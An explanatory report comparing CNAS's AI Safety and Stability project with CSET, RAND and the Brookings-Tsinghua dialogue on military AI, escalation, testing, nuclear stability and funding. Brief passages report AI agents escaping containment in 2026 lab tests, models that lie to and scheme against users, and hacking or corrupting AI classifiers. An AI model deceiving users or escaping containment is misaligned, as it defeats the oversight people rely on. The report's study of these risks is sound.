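# The CNAS AI Safety and Stability Project compared with CSET, RAND and Brookings on military AI

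## What is the CNAS project, and what are the other three?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington that studies US defense and foreign policy. In August 2022 it began a multi-year project on artificial intelligence (AI) in national security, called AI Safety and Stability. The project's researchers study how military AI can fail and how rivalry over the technology could lead to war. Three other bodies of work cover many of the same topics: research at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), research at the RAND Corporation, and an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts that the Brookings Institution runs with Tsinghua University in Beijing. CNAS, CSET and RAND have all received money from Open Philanthropy.

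### How AI could bring about a war nobody wanted

CNAS (2022) gave two reasons for concern when it announced the project. AI systems have safety and security flaws and may fail in unexpected ways, and one country's choices in a military competition can undermine stability for the rest.

Each problem can make the other worse. For example, two nuclear-armed rivals in a crisis might each use AI to watch the other's forces. If one side's software mistakes a routine exercise for preparation for an attack, its commanders might raise their alert level. The other side's software could then correctly detect the alert and recommend moving missiles out of their bases. Both governments would now have real evidence of hostile preparations, and each would have a reason to strike first.

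In this example, strategic stability has broken down. Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear rivals have no incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A submarine armed with nuclear missiles provides this capability if no enemy can find it. If better sensors and software made the submarine easy to find, its owner might fear losing it and feel pressure to fire early. Stability also depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. These systems include the satellites that detect missile launches. A false warning from them could reach a head of state who has minutes to decide.

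Escalation means a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and analysts sort it by what people intended:

- It is accidental if no one ordered the act: a drone's software malfunctions and the drone fires on a border patrol.
- It is inadvertent if an intended act had an unforeseen effect: an air force bombs a radar to clear a path for its planes, unaware that the enemy also relies on that radar to detect nuclear attack.
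- It is deliberate if a government chooses it, for instance because it believes its AI gives it an advantage that will soon disappear.

One remedy is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which checks that a military system works as intended. For example, engineers might test a target-recognition program trained on pictures of desert in snow, or against decoys, before any unit uses it. Good TEVV makes a country's own systems more reliable but doesn't reassure its rivals. To reassure them, states use confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of war by misunderstanding without limiting weapons. A familiar example is giving advance notice of a missile test.

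### The project from 2022 to 2026

CNAS had worked on these questions before. Carnegie Corporation of New York's web page *Center for a New American Security* lists a 24-month grant to CNAS, dated September 2018, for work on AI and international security. CNAS used the money for workshops and commissioned papers to lay the foundation for a field of study, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and International Stability Project*. A smaller grant of $101,187, described in Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security Risks from Militarized AI*, supported a working group on confidence-building measures for military AI, made up of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts.

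The 2022 project was larger and involved five of CNAS's research programs. At the launch CNAS named three lines of work: catastrophic AI failures, the Defense Department's processes for ensuring its AI is safe and trustworthy, and the governance of compute, the specialized chips and data centers used to train and run AI. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability*, a later CNAS description of the project, lists two more, on Chinese and Russian decision-making. CNAS saw a gap in American understanding of how China might use AI for military purposes. It was interested in Russia because Moscow had shown itself willing to field automated systems even when they performed poorly.

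The project's name changed from "Safety" to "Security" between May and December 2025. CNAS's program page *America's AI Leadership* still used "Safety" when it carried news of the AI deals that the White House announced with Gulf states that May. On December 18, CNAS (2025) announced three hires as it expanded its "AI Security and Stability Initiative". The lines of work also changed, as a comparison with the renamed project's description, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, shows.

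| Subject | At launch, August 2022 | Later, as "Safety and Stability" | As "Security and Stability" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI failures and dangers | Catastrophic failures | Catastrophic failures, including accidents and unauthorized use | Risks from advanced AI: dangerous capabilities, loss of control, US-China competition |
| US military AI | Defense Department processes for safe, secure and trusted AI | Test and evaluation, with new standards and metrics | Ways military AI may fail, and policies to make it safe and trustworthy |
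| Compute | Opportunities for governance | What makes compute easier or harder to control | Governance that preserves US advantage and leverage |
| China | None | Chinese military AI and its effect on stability | AI risks in the US-China security relationship |
| Russia | None | Russian military AI and its effect on stability | None |
| Economic policy | None | None | Economic tools to shape how AI develops and spreads |

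CNAS has added a line of work on economic policy and dropped the one on Russia. The Transatlantic Security Program is no longer listed among the participating programs, although its director, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, remains among the project's experts. In place of the work on catastrophic failures, which has no direct successor, CNAS has a broader line on advanced AI. It covers cyber operations, biological weapons, nuclear stability, the financial sector and the risk that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escape human control. Accidents with military systems now belong mainly under the line on US military AI.

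The project's stated purpose also changed, from understanding AI risks and finding steps to improve "AI safety and stability in national security applications" to informing government decisions on the policy issues that will most affect the future of AI development. That is a much wider field than military use. The new introduction no longer includes an explicit call for confidence-building measures, though an earlier CNAS report on them is still in the reading list. CNAS gives no reason for these changes in its descriptions of the project. The renamed project still has a line on making military AI safe, so the word "safety" in the title is a poor guide to what changed.

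The project's test-and-evaluation work may have become harder to pursue, because it was meant to rely mostly on direct contact with defense officials, military laboratories and industry. In 2026, the Defense Department announced that it would limit institutional ties with several Washington think tanks, including CNAS, according to *Center for a New American Security*, an entry on InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center.

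On November 10, 2026, CNAS launched an AI Policy Lab. In a press release reposted by Targeted News Service, CNAS called the Lab "a major expansion" of more than a decade of work on AI and national security. The Lab thus expands CNAS's AI research in general, which includes the project. Before the Lab existed, CNAS placed the project within its Technology and National Security Program, under the heading of securing and extending American leadership in AI.

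### Which reports and people belong to the project

Not all of CNAS's many publications on military AI come from the project. The most reliable guide to which ones do is the 24-entry reading list that accompanies the project's description. The list did not change when the project was renamed. Its main reports are *Safe and Effective*, on how the Defense Department tests AI; *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*; *Catalyzing Crisis*, on AI and catastrophic risk; *Promethean Rivalry*, on AI and great-power competition; *Lessons in Learning*; *Secure, Governable Chips*; and a report on AI and biological risks. Most of the other entries are short commentary, and one is a Netflix documentary about autonomous weapons.

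The list doesn't exactly match the project's output. It includes *AI and International Stability: Risks and Confidence-Building Measures*, which CNAS also credits to the earlier project that Carnegie funded. It omits *Averting AI Armageddon*, a 2025 CNAS report on nuclear weapons and AI in the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia. It also omits the studies of chip smuggling, computing partnerships abroad and AI-enabled cyber weapons that CNAS cited in December 2025 when it described the initiative's growth. *Lessons in Learning*, on getting autonomous military systems to work together, is the only work cited then that is on the list. CNAS's homepage features two reports from September 2026, Paul Scharre's *The AGI Moment* and a study by Josh Wallin and Carlton Haelig of AI agents in the US military. Although Scharre and Wallin are project experts, both reports are best treated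 as part of CNAS's wider work.

The overlap follows from how CNAS staffs the project, which is more a shared agenda and budget than a department. Scharre, who was director of studies at the launch and is now executive vice president, heads the list of experts, and most of the others hold posts in the participating research programs. Only two people on the latest list, Michael Depp and Liam Epstein, have the project in their job titles.

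### CSET, RAND and the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

CSET, a research center within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, opened in 2019. It serves policymakers, mostly in Washington, with studies that draw on large datasets and Chinese-language sources. For a 2025 report, its analysts examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military to identify which companies supply it, according to the center's annual report (CSET, 2026). The center also maintains public data tools, briefs officials and testifies before Congress. Unlike CNAS, which promises recommendations for policymakers, CSET commits in its *Funding Policy* to provide data and analysis and not to advocate for policies, though its publications may include a researcher's view of which actions would promote security.

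RAND, founded in 1948, is far older and larger. It is a nonprofit research organization with a graduate school and offices in the United States, Europe and Australia. Paying clients commission much of its research, and it operates four federally funded research and development centers, which are independent bodies that carry out studies for the US government. Military AI is a small part of its work, which also covers health care and education. The unit closest to the CNAS project is RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive tasks). According to RAND's *Stability*, the center's researchers assess how competition to develop advanced AI affects crises and strategic stability, and look for strategies to prevent a great-power war over it.

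The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is a series of meetings, with no research staff comparable to the others'. Brookings, a Washington think tank, convenes it with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. These are Track II talks, held between experts from rival countries who do not represent their governments. The teams began meeting around 2019, meet in neutral countries and held their ninth session in Munich in February 2024. They work discreetly, and Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that this was partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to talk directly. The dialogue has therefore published little compared with a research center: commentaries, a few shared understandings and a glossary that sets American and Chinese official definitions of AI terms side by side.

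### Who pays

Open Philanthropy has funded the CNAS project from the start. In July 2022, a month before the launch, it recommended $5,149,398 over three years for CNAS's work on AI policy and governance, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security*. (Good Ventures is the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.) The grant description does not name the project, but the date and CNAS's credit to Open Philanthropy make this very likely its founding money. The grant averages about $1.7 million a year, roughly an eighth of the $14.1 million in revenue that InfluenceWatch gives for CNAS in 2024. CNAS now credits Coefficient Giving, the name Open Philanthropy took in 2025 according to Longterm Wiki, so the support has continued.

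CSET has received much more from Open Philanthropy. The center began with a grant of $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* also lists an $8 million grant from January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* confirms a further $38.9 million over three years, awarded that August. The three grants total $101.9 million. CSET put the 2021 increase at $42 million, but also gave a total above $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top tier of CSET's cumulative donor list, at $10 million or more. It is not on the list of donors who made gifts in 2025, which is led by Google.org and an individual, Craig Falls. Companies with a stake in AI policy, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Scale AI, have given smaller sums.

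Open Philanthropy has given RAND substantial sums, but they are a small part of its revenue. It gave $5.5 million in April 2023, which appears to have been its first gift, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* records another $10.5 million that October. Gifts of $5 million and $2.5 million followed in 2024, and one of $6 million, for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, came after July of that year. All five gifts, totaling $29.5 million, were for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who had earlier been CSET's founding director, to spend at his discretion. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show total revenue of $555.7 million in fiscal 2025 alone. Federal agencies supplied 92 percent of its US contract and grant revenue, so if any funder has influence over RAND as a whole, it is the US government.

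In explaining its first CSET grant, Open Philanthropy argued that national security policymakers focus too much on technological superiority, which does not by itself prevent accidents or arms races. It took this point from *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, wrote for CNAS, and it had paid for outreach about that report. It also publicly acknowledged that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and prompt harmful regulation, and that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Its funding for CSET grew even though Matheny had left by August 2021.

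The recipients say that donors do not decide their findings. CSET says its research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and its own staff's judgment, and it requires employees to disclose outside interests. RAND says only evidence guides its research, however a project is funded. Nothing in the grant terms contradicts them. But a funder can shape a field by choosing whom to support, without influencing any conclusions, and Open Philanthropy chose CSET partly because it found Matheny "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies". When CNAS, CSET and RAND authors all warn that a race for superiority can make a country less safe, their agreement is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among three groups with no common funder. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue offers a partial check because its money came from elsewhere. Brookings names the Berggruen Institute, a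 Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, as funders.

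## How do CNAS and CSET differ on AI failures and escalation?

Researchers at both CNAS and CSET warn that military AI could make war between the United States and China more likely. CSET's main work on escalation is about AI failures, while CNAS's is mostly about AI that works well enough to change the balance of power.

### Three ways a failure could escalate a crisis

In *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, a 2023 brief for CSET, Hoffman and Kim argue that militaries using AI to reduce uncertainty also take on a new kind. Leaders in a crisis are unsure what is happening on the battlefield, what the enemy intends and whether their own forces could withstand an attack, and they hope AI will make these things clearer. But AI systems make predictions from patterns in data, so there is always some chance they will fail in strange ways. Leaders who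 rely on them don't know how likely such a failure is or how much damage it would do. Engineers can't simply remove the problem, because fixing one weakness in a system often worsens another.

An earlier brief, CSET's *AI Accidents*, covered failures of robustness (the system can't cope with unfamiliar conditions), specification (it pursues a different goal from the one its designers wanted) and assurance (its operators can't properly monitor or control it). Hoffman and Kim asked what failures could do in a confrontation between governments. They describe three routes to escalation:

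- **Accidental:** An attack that uses AI, or that interferes with the enemy's AI, causes failures that the attacker did not foresee and that spread to other systems.
- **Inadvertent:** An AI system that is insecure, poorly trained or unsuited to the problem gives leaders bad information, and they act on it.
- **Deliberate:** Leaders discover that someone has compromised one of their AI systems. They begin to doubt that critical forces are reliable or would survive an attack, and if war looks imminent they may choose to escalate.

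A crisis between two nuclear-armed countries can illustrate all three. Suppose one country has hacked the other's early-warning classifier, a program that sorts satellite readings into missile launches and harmless events such as forest fires.

Escalation would be accidental if the hackers were ordered only to hide activity at one of their own bases, but their changes made the program report launches somewhere else. An automated missile-defense battery might then fire interceptors at nothing without anyone ordering it to, and the hackers' own military might mistake the interceptors for an attack.

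The escalation would be inadvertent if commanders believed the false report and moved their missiles out of their bases as a precaution, which the other side could see as preparation for a strike.

A hack could lead to deliberate escalation even without producing a false report. Technicians might find it before it did any harm, but their leaders would still have to ask what else the hackers had altered and whether a real attack would trigger any warning. If the leaders expected war within days, they might strike while they still trusted the rest of their forces.

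The example also shows a problem with one of Hoffman and Kim's recommendations, safeguards that detect when someone has compromised an AI system. An alarm like this would help prevent inadvertent escalation, because commanders would know to distrust the classifier. But if it went off during a crisis, it could also cause the panic that leads to deliberate escalation. Better engineering can't prevent every kind of escalation, which is a good reason to take seriously their proposal that the United States commit to restraint in attacking AI systems where the risk of escalation is high.

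### The five CNAS pathways

CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (Stokes, Sullivan and Greene, 2023) takes a wider view. It identifies five pathways by which military AI could increase "strategic risks", meaning the risk of armed conflict or the threat of nuclear war between the United States and China. It avoids the term "strategic stability" because that term has many competing definitions. Stokes explained the five pathways to a congressional commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024).

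| Pathway | How it could raise the risk of war | Technical failure or shift in power? |
|---|---|---|
| Military balance | Many separate improvements together give China an edge | Shift in power |
| Decision-making and information | Leaders have less time to decide, receive bad information or face large-scale information operations | Technical failure in part (bad information) |
| Uncrewed autonomous systems | Leaders use drones more readily than crewed craft; a rival finds a drone's action provocative; a drone malfunctions | Technical failure in part (malfunction) |
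| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | AI finds patterns in huge amounts of data and allows new kinds of surveillance where norms are weak | Mostly shift in power |
| Command, control and communications | Better command systems, and better attacks on them, make each side fear it must use its forces or lose them | Mostly shift in power |

Only two of the five pathways involve technical failure, and each of those also includes dangers from AI that works as intended. Stokes thinks the military balance is perhaps the most likely source of risk. In the near term, he expects the most practical uses of AI to be in maintenance, logistics, training and decision support. These uses rarely attract much attention, but they would give China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), more capability for the same money. If improvements across the force shifted the balance in Beijing's favor,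 the risk of conflict could rise even if no AI system failed.

This difference affects what the United States should want from China. If the main danger is failure, the United States benefits when Chinese military AI becomes more reliable, and Hoffman and Kim want the United States to encourage China to take precautions similar to its own. But more reliable Chinese AI could make things worse if the main danger is a shift in power. The first two recommendations from Stokes, Sullivan and Greene are to constrain China's progress in military AI and to keep American capabilities on the cutting edge.

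CNAS and CSET still overlap considerably. CNAS also favors negotiations with China to reduce risk, and Stokes suggests exchanging selected information about testing. But an American lead can frighten Beijing just as a Chinese lead would frighten Washington, an objection that applies to CNAS's first two recommendations but mostly not to Hoffman and Kim's proposals. Stokes himself reports that Chinese experts fear American AI could weaken China's nuclear deterrent, and that this may be one reason China is expanding its arsenal.

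### Testing AI and training the people who use it

CNAS's most direct work on technical failure is Josh Wallin's research on testing, which CNAS has described as part of the project. In *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, March 2025), Wallin recommends that the Defense Department use its contracts to make developers share more about how they design their systems. He also recommends having operators work with developers from the start, using shared simulation tools that have been checked against reality, and setting measurable standards for "responsible AI".

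At the report's launch, covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Wallin gave an example of what goes wrong without this. A Pentagon research agency had built a dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in a simulator. When the agency put it in a real aircraft, test pilots kept switching it off, often because of the same novel behavior that had excited people in simulation. If pilots had been involved earlier, they could have said what they would accept.

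Nobody can test every combination of circumstances, which is the harder problem. Wallin is particularly concerned about how autonomous systems will interact once people have a smaller role, a subject he took up in *Lessons in Learning*, published that May. CNAS explained that human pilots can coordinate through training, intuition and conversation, but developers must program coordination into autonomous systems in advance, even when different companies make them. Wallin's concern is close to Hoffman and Kim's accidental route, in which a fault spreads from one system to others.

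Jack Shanahan warned at the same launch that competition with China creates pressure to cut testing short. Shanahan, a retired general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and is now an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. Wallin worried that excessive process would slow the department down, for instance if it tested personnel software as though it were a weapon.

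CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) lists 22 testing practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts developed in unofficial talks. One is to identify catastrophic errors in advance and plan how to prevent them, especially in strategic command systems. Another is that states should follow the precautionary principle, which favors caution and review when a technology's effects are unknown, until they have more experience with military AI. This second practice is more cautious than anything in Wallin's main recommendations.

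CSET's researchers concentrate on what happens after the software reaches a headquarters. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) examine decision-support systems, which gather and analyze data and suggest options to a commander, who decides. They distinguish predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. A program may calculate a missile's path very well and still be a poor guide to what an enemy general will do, because data about war is scarce and some uncertainty can't be removed. Large language models add to the danger by presenting false information confidently or inventing reasons for a recommendation.

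The safeguards in CSET's summary of this work are mostly for commanders and their units:

- Commanders should specify when, where and for what purposes their forces may use a system.
- Operators involved in lethal operations should have to pass an examination.
- Units should renew their certification regularly.
- Each unit should have a responsible AI officer, who records mistakes and harms much as the services already record accidents.

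Wallin's proposals and CSET's mostly complement each other. In the early-warning example, a realistic simulation might expose a classifier that mistakes sunlight for a launch, and a trained operator might question a false alert that testers had missed. Neither set of proposals does much about leaders who discover a hack and lose confidence in their forces. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons doesn't cover software that recommends targets or courses of action. CSET's safeguards would apply to such software, so the Pentagon could ignore them without breaching the directive.

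### From warning about AI to helping the military use it

CSET's tone has changed more than CNAS's. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) starts from the success of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support platform. In 2022, 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By early 2026, every US combatant command had licenses for it. Central Command has since used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

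The figure of 20 people for 2,000 is an impressive reduction in staff, but it doesn't measure whether the smaller team chose its targets better or harmed fewer civilians. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use it mainly to ask where else the military could make similar gains, and they work through two cases.

The first is ammunition resupply. Artillery units that find targets faster also run out of ammunition faster. Planners rely on status reports that are often incomplete or inaccurate, and they coordinate deliveries by voice, email and chat. With the right data, Maven could keep a draft ammunition order up to date, ready for a commander to approve, and plan delivery routes much as parcel companies do.

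The second case is the air tasking cycle, in which planners turn a commander's guidance into a day of air missions. It takes 72 hours, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War. Planners choose targets, match weapons and aircraft to them, schedule crews and refueling, and write the detailed orders. They lock the target list 36 hours before the missions begin, because one late change can affect the whole schedule. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that software could cut the time needed to allocate aircraft from 12 to 18 hours down to a few hours, including human review. They would leave the choice of weapons and the detailed tactical planning to experienced people.

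Different headquarters often work from different versions of the same spreadsheet, so a planner with an old copy might send aircraft to bomb a site that colleagues had already moved to the no-strike list. A single shared database would make such mistakes less likely. The main obstacle is getting the data. For example, software might find two available aircraft and two available pilots for a mission but be unable to check whether the pilots are qualified to use the weapon, because only their squadron holds that record.

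Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco still list many risks. Officers may think less critically, trust the computer too much and stop cross-checking information. Their superiors may cut the time and people available for difficult judgments. The AI may also fail without warning, and some programs report wrong answers with high confidence. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reject one large AI agent that "does it all" and prefer narrow tools. This fits Hoffman and Kim's advice to use AI for narrow questions and leave judgments about an enemy's intentions to people.

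Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco do not include escalation in their list, however, even though a shorter air tasking cycle could leave both sides with less time to think during a crisis, one of the dangers Stokes describes. They say that commanders could use the time they save either to respond faster or to review their plans more carefully, but the pressure to respond faster would be strong in a war.

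CNAS has less of a shift to make, since Stokes, Sullivan and Greene were already urging the United States to build up its military AI in 2023. Its recent work goes into more practical detail. In *Behind the Front Line* (2026), Wallin and Haelig look for near-term opportunities for AI agents across the Defense Department. A contributor to CNAS (2026) told technology companies in August that if they weren't racing toward generative AI as fast as the department, they were "already behind".

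CNAS also continues to publish warnings. An April 2026 article in Foreign Policy by a CNAS author lists new kinds of failure, vulnerability to hacking, and models that lie to their users and scheme against them. *Sovereign Agents*, a report featured by CNAS, opens with summer 2026 disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. These dangers are stranger than most in *Beyond Targeting*, and they matter more for AI agents than for scheduling software.

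CNAS and CSET both now help the military adopt AI, and both still warn about it. The change at CSET is partly because different researchers were writing about different subjects. Hoffman and Kim wrote about crises between governments, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote about military staff work. CSET's researchers still write about escalation in their work on China.

### How they study China's military

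For CSET's largest recent study in this area, *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, used a model to translate them, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

They found requests for tools to detect American ships and submarines, generate deepfakes, predict political unrest and control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Most of the projects had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were experimental.

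The requests are strong evidence of what the PLA wants, but weaker evidence of what it has. The researchers had no classified documents. They did not try to count the requests by type, because many were vague or covered several tasks. The requests are no longer online and the researchers do not cite them individually, so the work would be hard for outsiders to check.

Stokes relies more on strategy documents, leaders' speeches and Pentagon reports, and he pays more attention to why China might fail. He lists corruption, rivalry between military services, a shortage of skilled staff and the Communist Party's insistence on political control. He was unsure whether that insistence would lead the PLA to distrust AI, because commanders can't see how it reaches its conclusions, or to prefer AI to unreliable people. In later CSET research, Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA sees decision-support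 systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps, which gives some support to the second possibility.

The two institutions are closer on policy toward China than they seem from their 2023 reports. Probasco and colleagues warn that looser American export controls would help the PLA, but they also recommend talks with Beijing on responsible use of decision-support systems, to reduce the chance of miscalculation and escalation. They add that American signals meant to calm a crisis may not work as they used to if Chinese leaders increasingly rely on AI to interpret world events.

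In a primer on catastrophic AI risks, CNAS (2024) argues that AI catastrophes are especially likely to originate in China, because of the Party's haste to develop AI, its poor record in crises and its censorship of news about accidents. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* partly supports this claim, since the Chinese experts it covers worry about the PLA's weak testing. But they also worry about cybersecurity and trustworthy AI, problems that the American military appears to share. And the AI agents that escaped containment in summer 2026 belonged to American companies. That doesn't refute the CNAS claim, because a Chinese company might have hidden a similar incident, but it makes the claim harder to accept without direct comparisons.

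### People and data in common

CNAS's work on China depends partly on CSET's. Stokes used the 343 equipment contracts from CSET's earlier study of purchases in 2020 to describe what the PLA was buying. He also drew on a 2019 statement to the same commission by Elsa Kania, then an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, who had written *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), one of CNAS's first studies of the subject.

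People associated with each institution have also appeared at the other's events. Helen Toner, who co-wrote CSET's 2025 report on decision-support systems, took part in a CNAS event in 2021. Danzig, who wrote CNAS's *Technology Roulette*, led a CSET panel on testing. Michèle Flournoy, a co-founder of CNAS, spoke on the panel and argued that the Pentagon's established testing system was poorly suited to AI, according to CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*. Wallin and Shanahan made much the same argument at CNAS in 2025.

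## How do CNAS and RAND differ on strategic stability?

Researchers at CNAS and RAND mostly study different questions about AI and nuclear weapons. RAND's main studies examine whether AI could help one country find and destroy another's nuclear forces, while CNAS's examine how governments should use AI in and around their own nuclear forces. They disagree more about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Several RAND authors want to make an attack over AGI less likely, while CNAS wants the US government to study ways to stop China from building AGI and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

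### Could AI find hidden missiles?

Accurate weapons have made fixed silos easy to destroy, so nuclear powers hide some of their missiles on submarines or mobile land launchers. The RAND study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) considered what would happen if AI could combine data from many sensors well enough to find these launchers. A country that could find them all could threaten a first strike without much fear of retaliation.

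The technology could be dangerous even if it didn't work, as long as a rival believed that it might. Geist and Lohn thought a system that almost worked might be even more dangerous than one that did, presumably because the rival would still have plenty of missiles and a strong reason to use them soon. They also worried about precise conventional weapons, because a threat to destroy missile launchers is much easier to believe if it doesn't involve using nuclear weapons.

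Their best evidence came from Russia, which feared that American targeting and missile defenses could leave it unable to retaliate. In 2015, Russian television showed plans for Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would cross the ocean by itself and deliver a huge warhead to the American coast. Russia was also investing again in large silo-based missiles, which it might have to launch during an attack because few would survive one. Planning to launch that quickly may discourage a surprise attack, but it leaves leaders very little time in a crisis to discover that a warning is false.

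The study is less useful as evidence about the technology. It drew on three workshops RAND held in 2017, at which nuclear and AI specialists tried to look ahead to 2040. At one of them, a group of mostly nuclear experts concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's launchers. A second group disagreed because it expected countries to fool the tracking systems. That group included a specialist in generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce convincing fakes.

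RAND's later work is closer to the second group's view. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) said that technologies of misdirection appeared to be winning. Geist also co-wrote *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, January 2026), which covers quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. The report advises the US military to use AI in ways that take advantage of numbers, deception, local initiative and resistance to cyberattack.

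They expect AI to favor hiding over searching, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. AI could run what they call "fog of war machines", which would coordinate decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. The searcher's AI would have to combine many conflicting reports into one picture. That problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases quickly.

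Cheap robots would also help the side that is hiding. The researchers use Lanchester's square law, a First World War model in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. If 300 advanced jets are each nine times as deadly as a cheap drone, their strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. A force of 950 drones has a strength of 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. A country that can build that many aircraft can also afford a lot of decoys.

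The mathematical argument is weaker than it sounds, because a problem that is NP-hard in the worst case can still have good approximate solutions most of the time. But an approximate solution is not much use for a nuclear first strike, because the attacker would have to find nearly every launcher at about the same moment, while the defender would need to save only a few. So if AI helps hiders in conventional war, it should also help nuclear forces survive. Geist and Lohn's warning would still apply if leaders in Moscow or Beijing doubted that their forces would survive.

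### How CNAS approaches nuclear risk

CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), by Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker, begins with China's nuclear buildup, which is turning a rivalry between two large nuclear powers into one among three. The paper divides the risks from AI into three areas: nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the nuclear balance, and entanglement. The nuclear balance includes Geist and Lohn's question about whether forces can survive. Entanglement occurs when conventional systems that use AI create nuclear risks, for instance by selecting a target that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces.

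The report also lists three factors that determine how risky a use of AI is: the role of humans, whether the AI is a single point of failure, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. An early-warning classifier, for example, is less dangerous if trained officers check its warnings, and even less so if they can compare them with ground radar reports. The third factor matters because an enemy might try to hack the classifier or feed it false signals.

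RAND's 2026 report partly addresses the third factor. Attackers in cyberspace now have the advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders must protect everything. Burdette and colleagues think AI could reduce that advantage by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws, although an enemy who took over a security program could do great damage. CNAS offers compatible advice on the same problem, recommending investment in AI for cyber and space defense, partly to reduce an enemy's incentive to attack those systems.

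CNAS's other recommendations are mostly about policy and diplomacy. It wants the United States to:

- decide exactly how and when to keep humans involved in every nuclear-related process
- consider AI when it reviews its own arsenal
- consult allies that depend on American nuclear protection
- promote norms for the safe use of AI around nuclear weapons
- pursue ways to manage crises with China and Russia, while expecting this to be difficult.

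Most participants in RAND's 2017 workshops doubted that governments could apply arms control to AI itself, but some pointed out that governments could monitor the sensor platforms a missile-hunting system would need. CNAS's recommendations don't include such monitoring, even though inspectors can count aircraft and satellites far more easily than they can examine software.

CNAS authors have also considered how AI could make nuclear war less likely. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Scharre and Depp argue that AI could improve early warning and make second-strike forces more resilient if people don't surrender their judgment to it. They want clearer American guidance, because without it the military might adopt AI dangerously or miss its benefits. Geist and Lohn had earlier also thought that a reliable AI adviser could reduce human error in a crisis,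 but many of the experts they consulted feared that an enemy would hack it or corrupt its training data.

The guidance may not be urgent. Scharre and Depp (2026) return to the subject in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* and report that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Defense Department, despite some work on protecting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from cyberattack. The department is more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They also see modest progress on human control of nuclear weapons, including China's 2024 agreement with the United States.

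If they are right about the department's priorities, entanglement deserves more attention than it usually gets. AI is spreading fastest through conventional forces, where the promise of human control over nuclear weapons doesn't apply. A commander could follow every rule about nuclear launches and still use AI to plan a conventional strike that the enemy mistakes for the start of a nuclear war.

### Do secure nuclear forces matter more than AI?

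Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw policy on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks AI's effect on strategic stability will depend on second-strike forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he argues that governments confident in their ability to retaliate will be less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. A government that fears losing its leaders and missiles within minutes might let a program with unknown flaws take over early warning to gain speed, while one that trusts its submarines to retaliate has little reason to. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, could find automation more tempting than the United States does.

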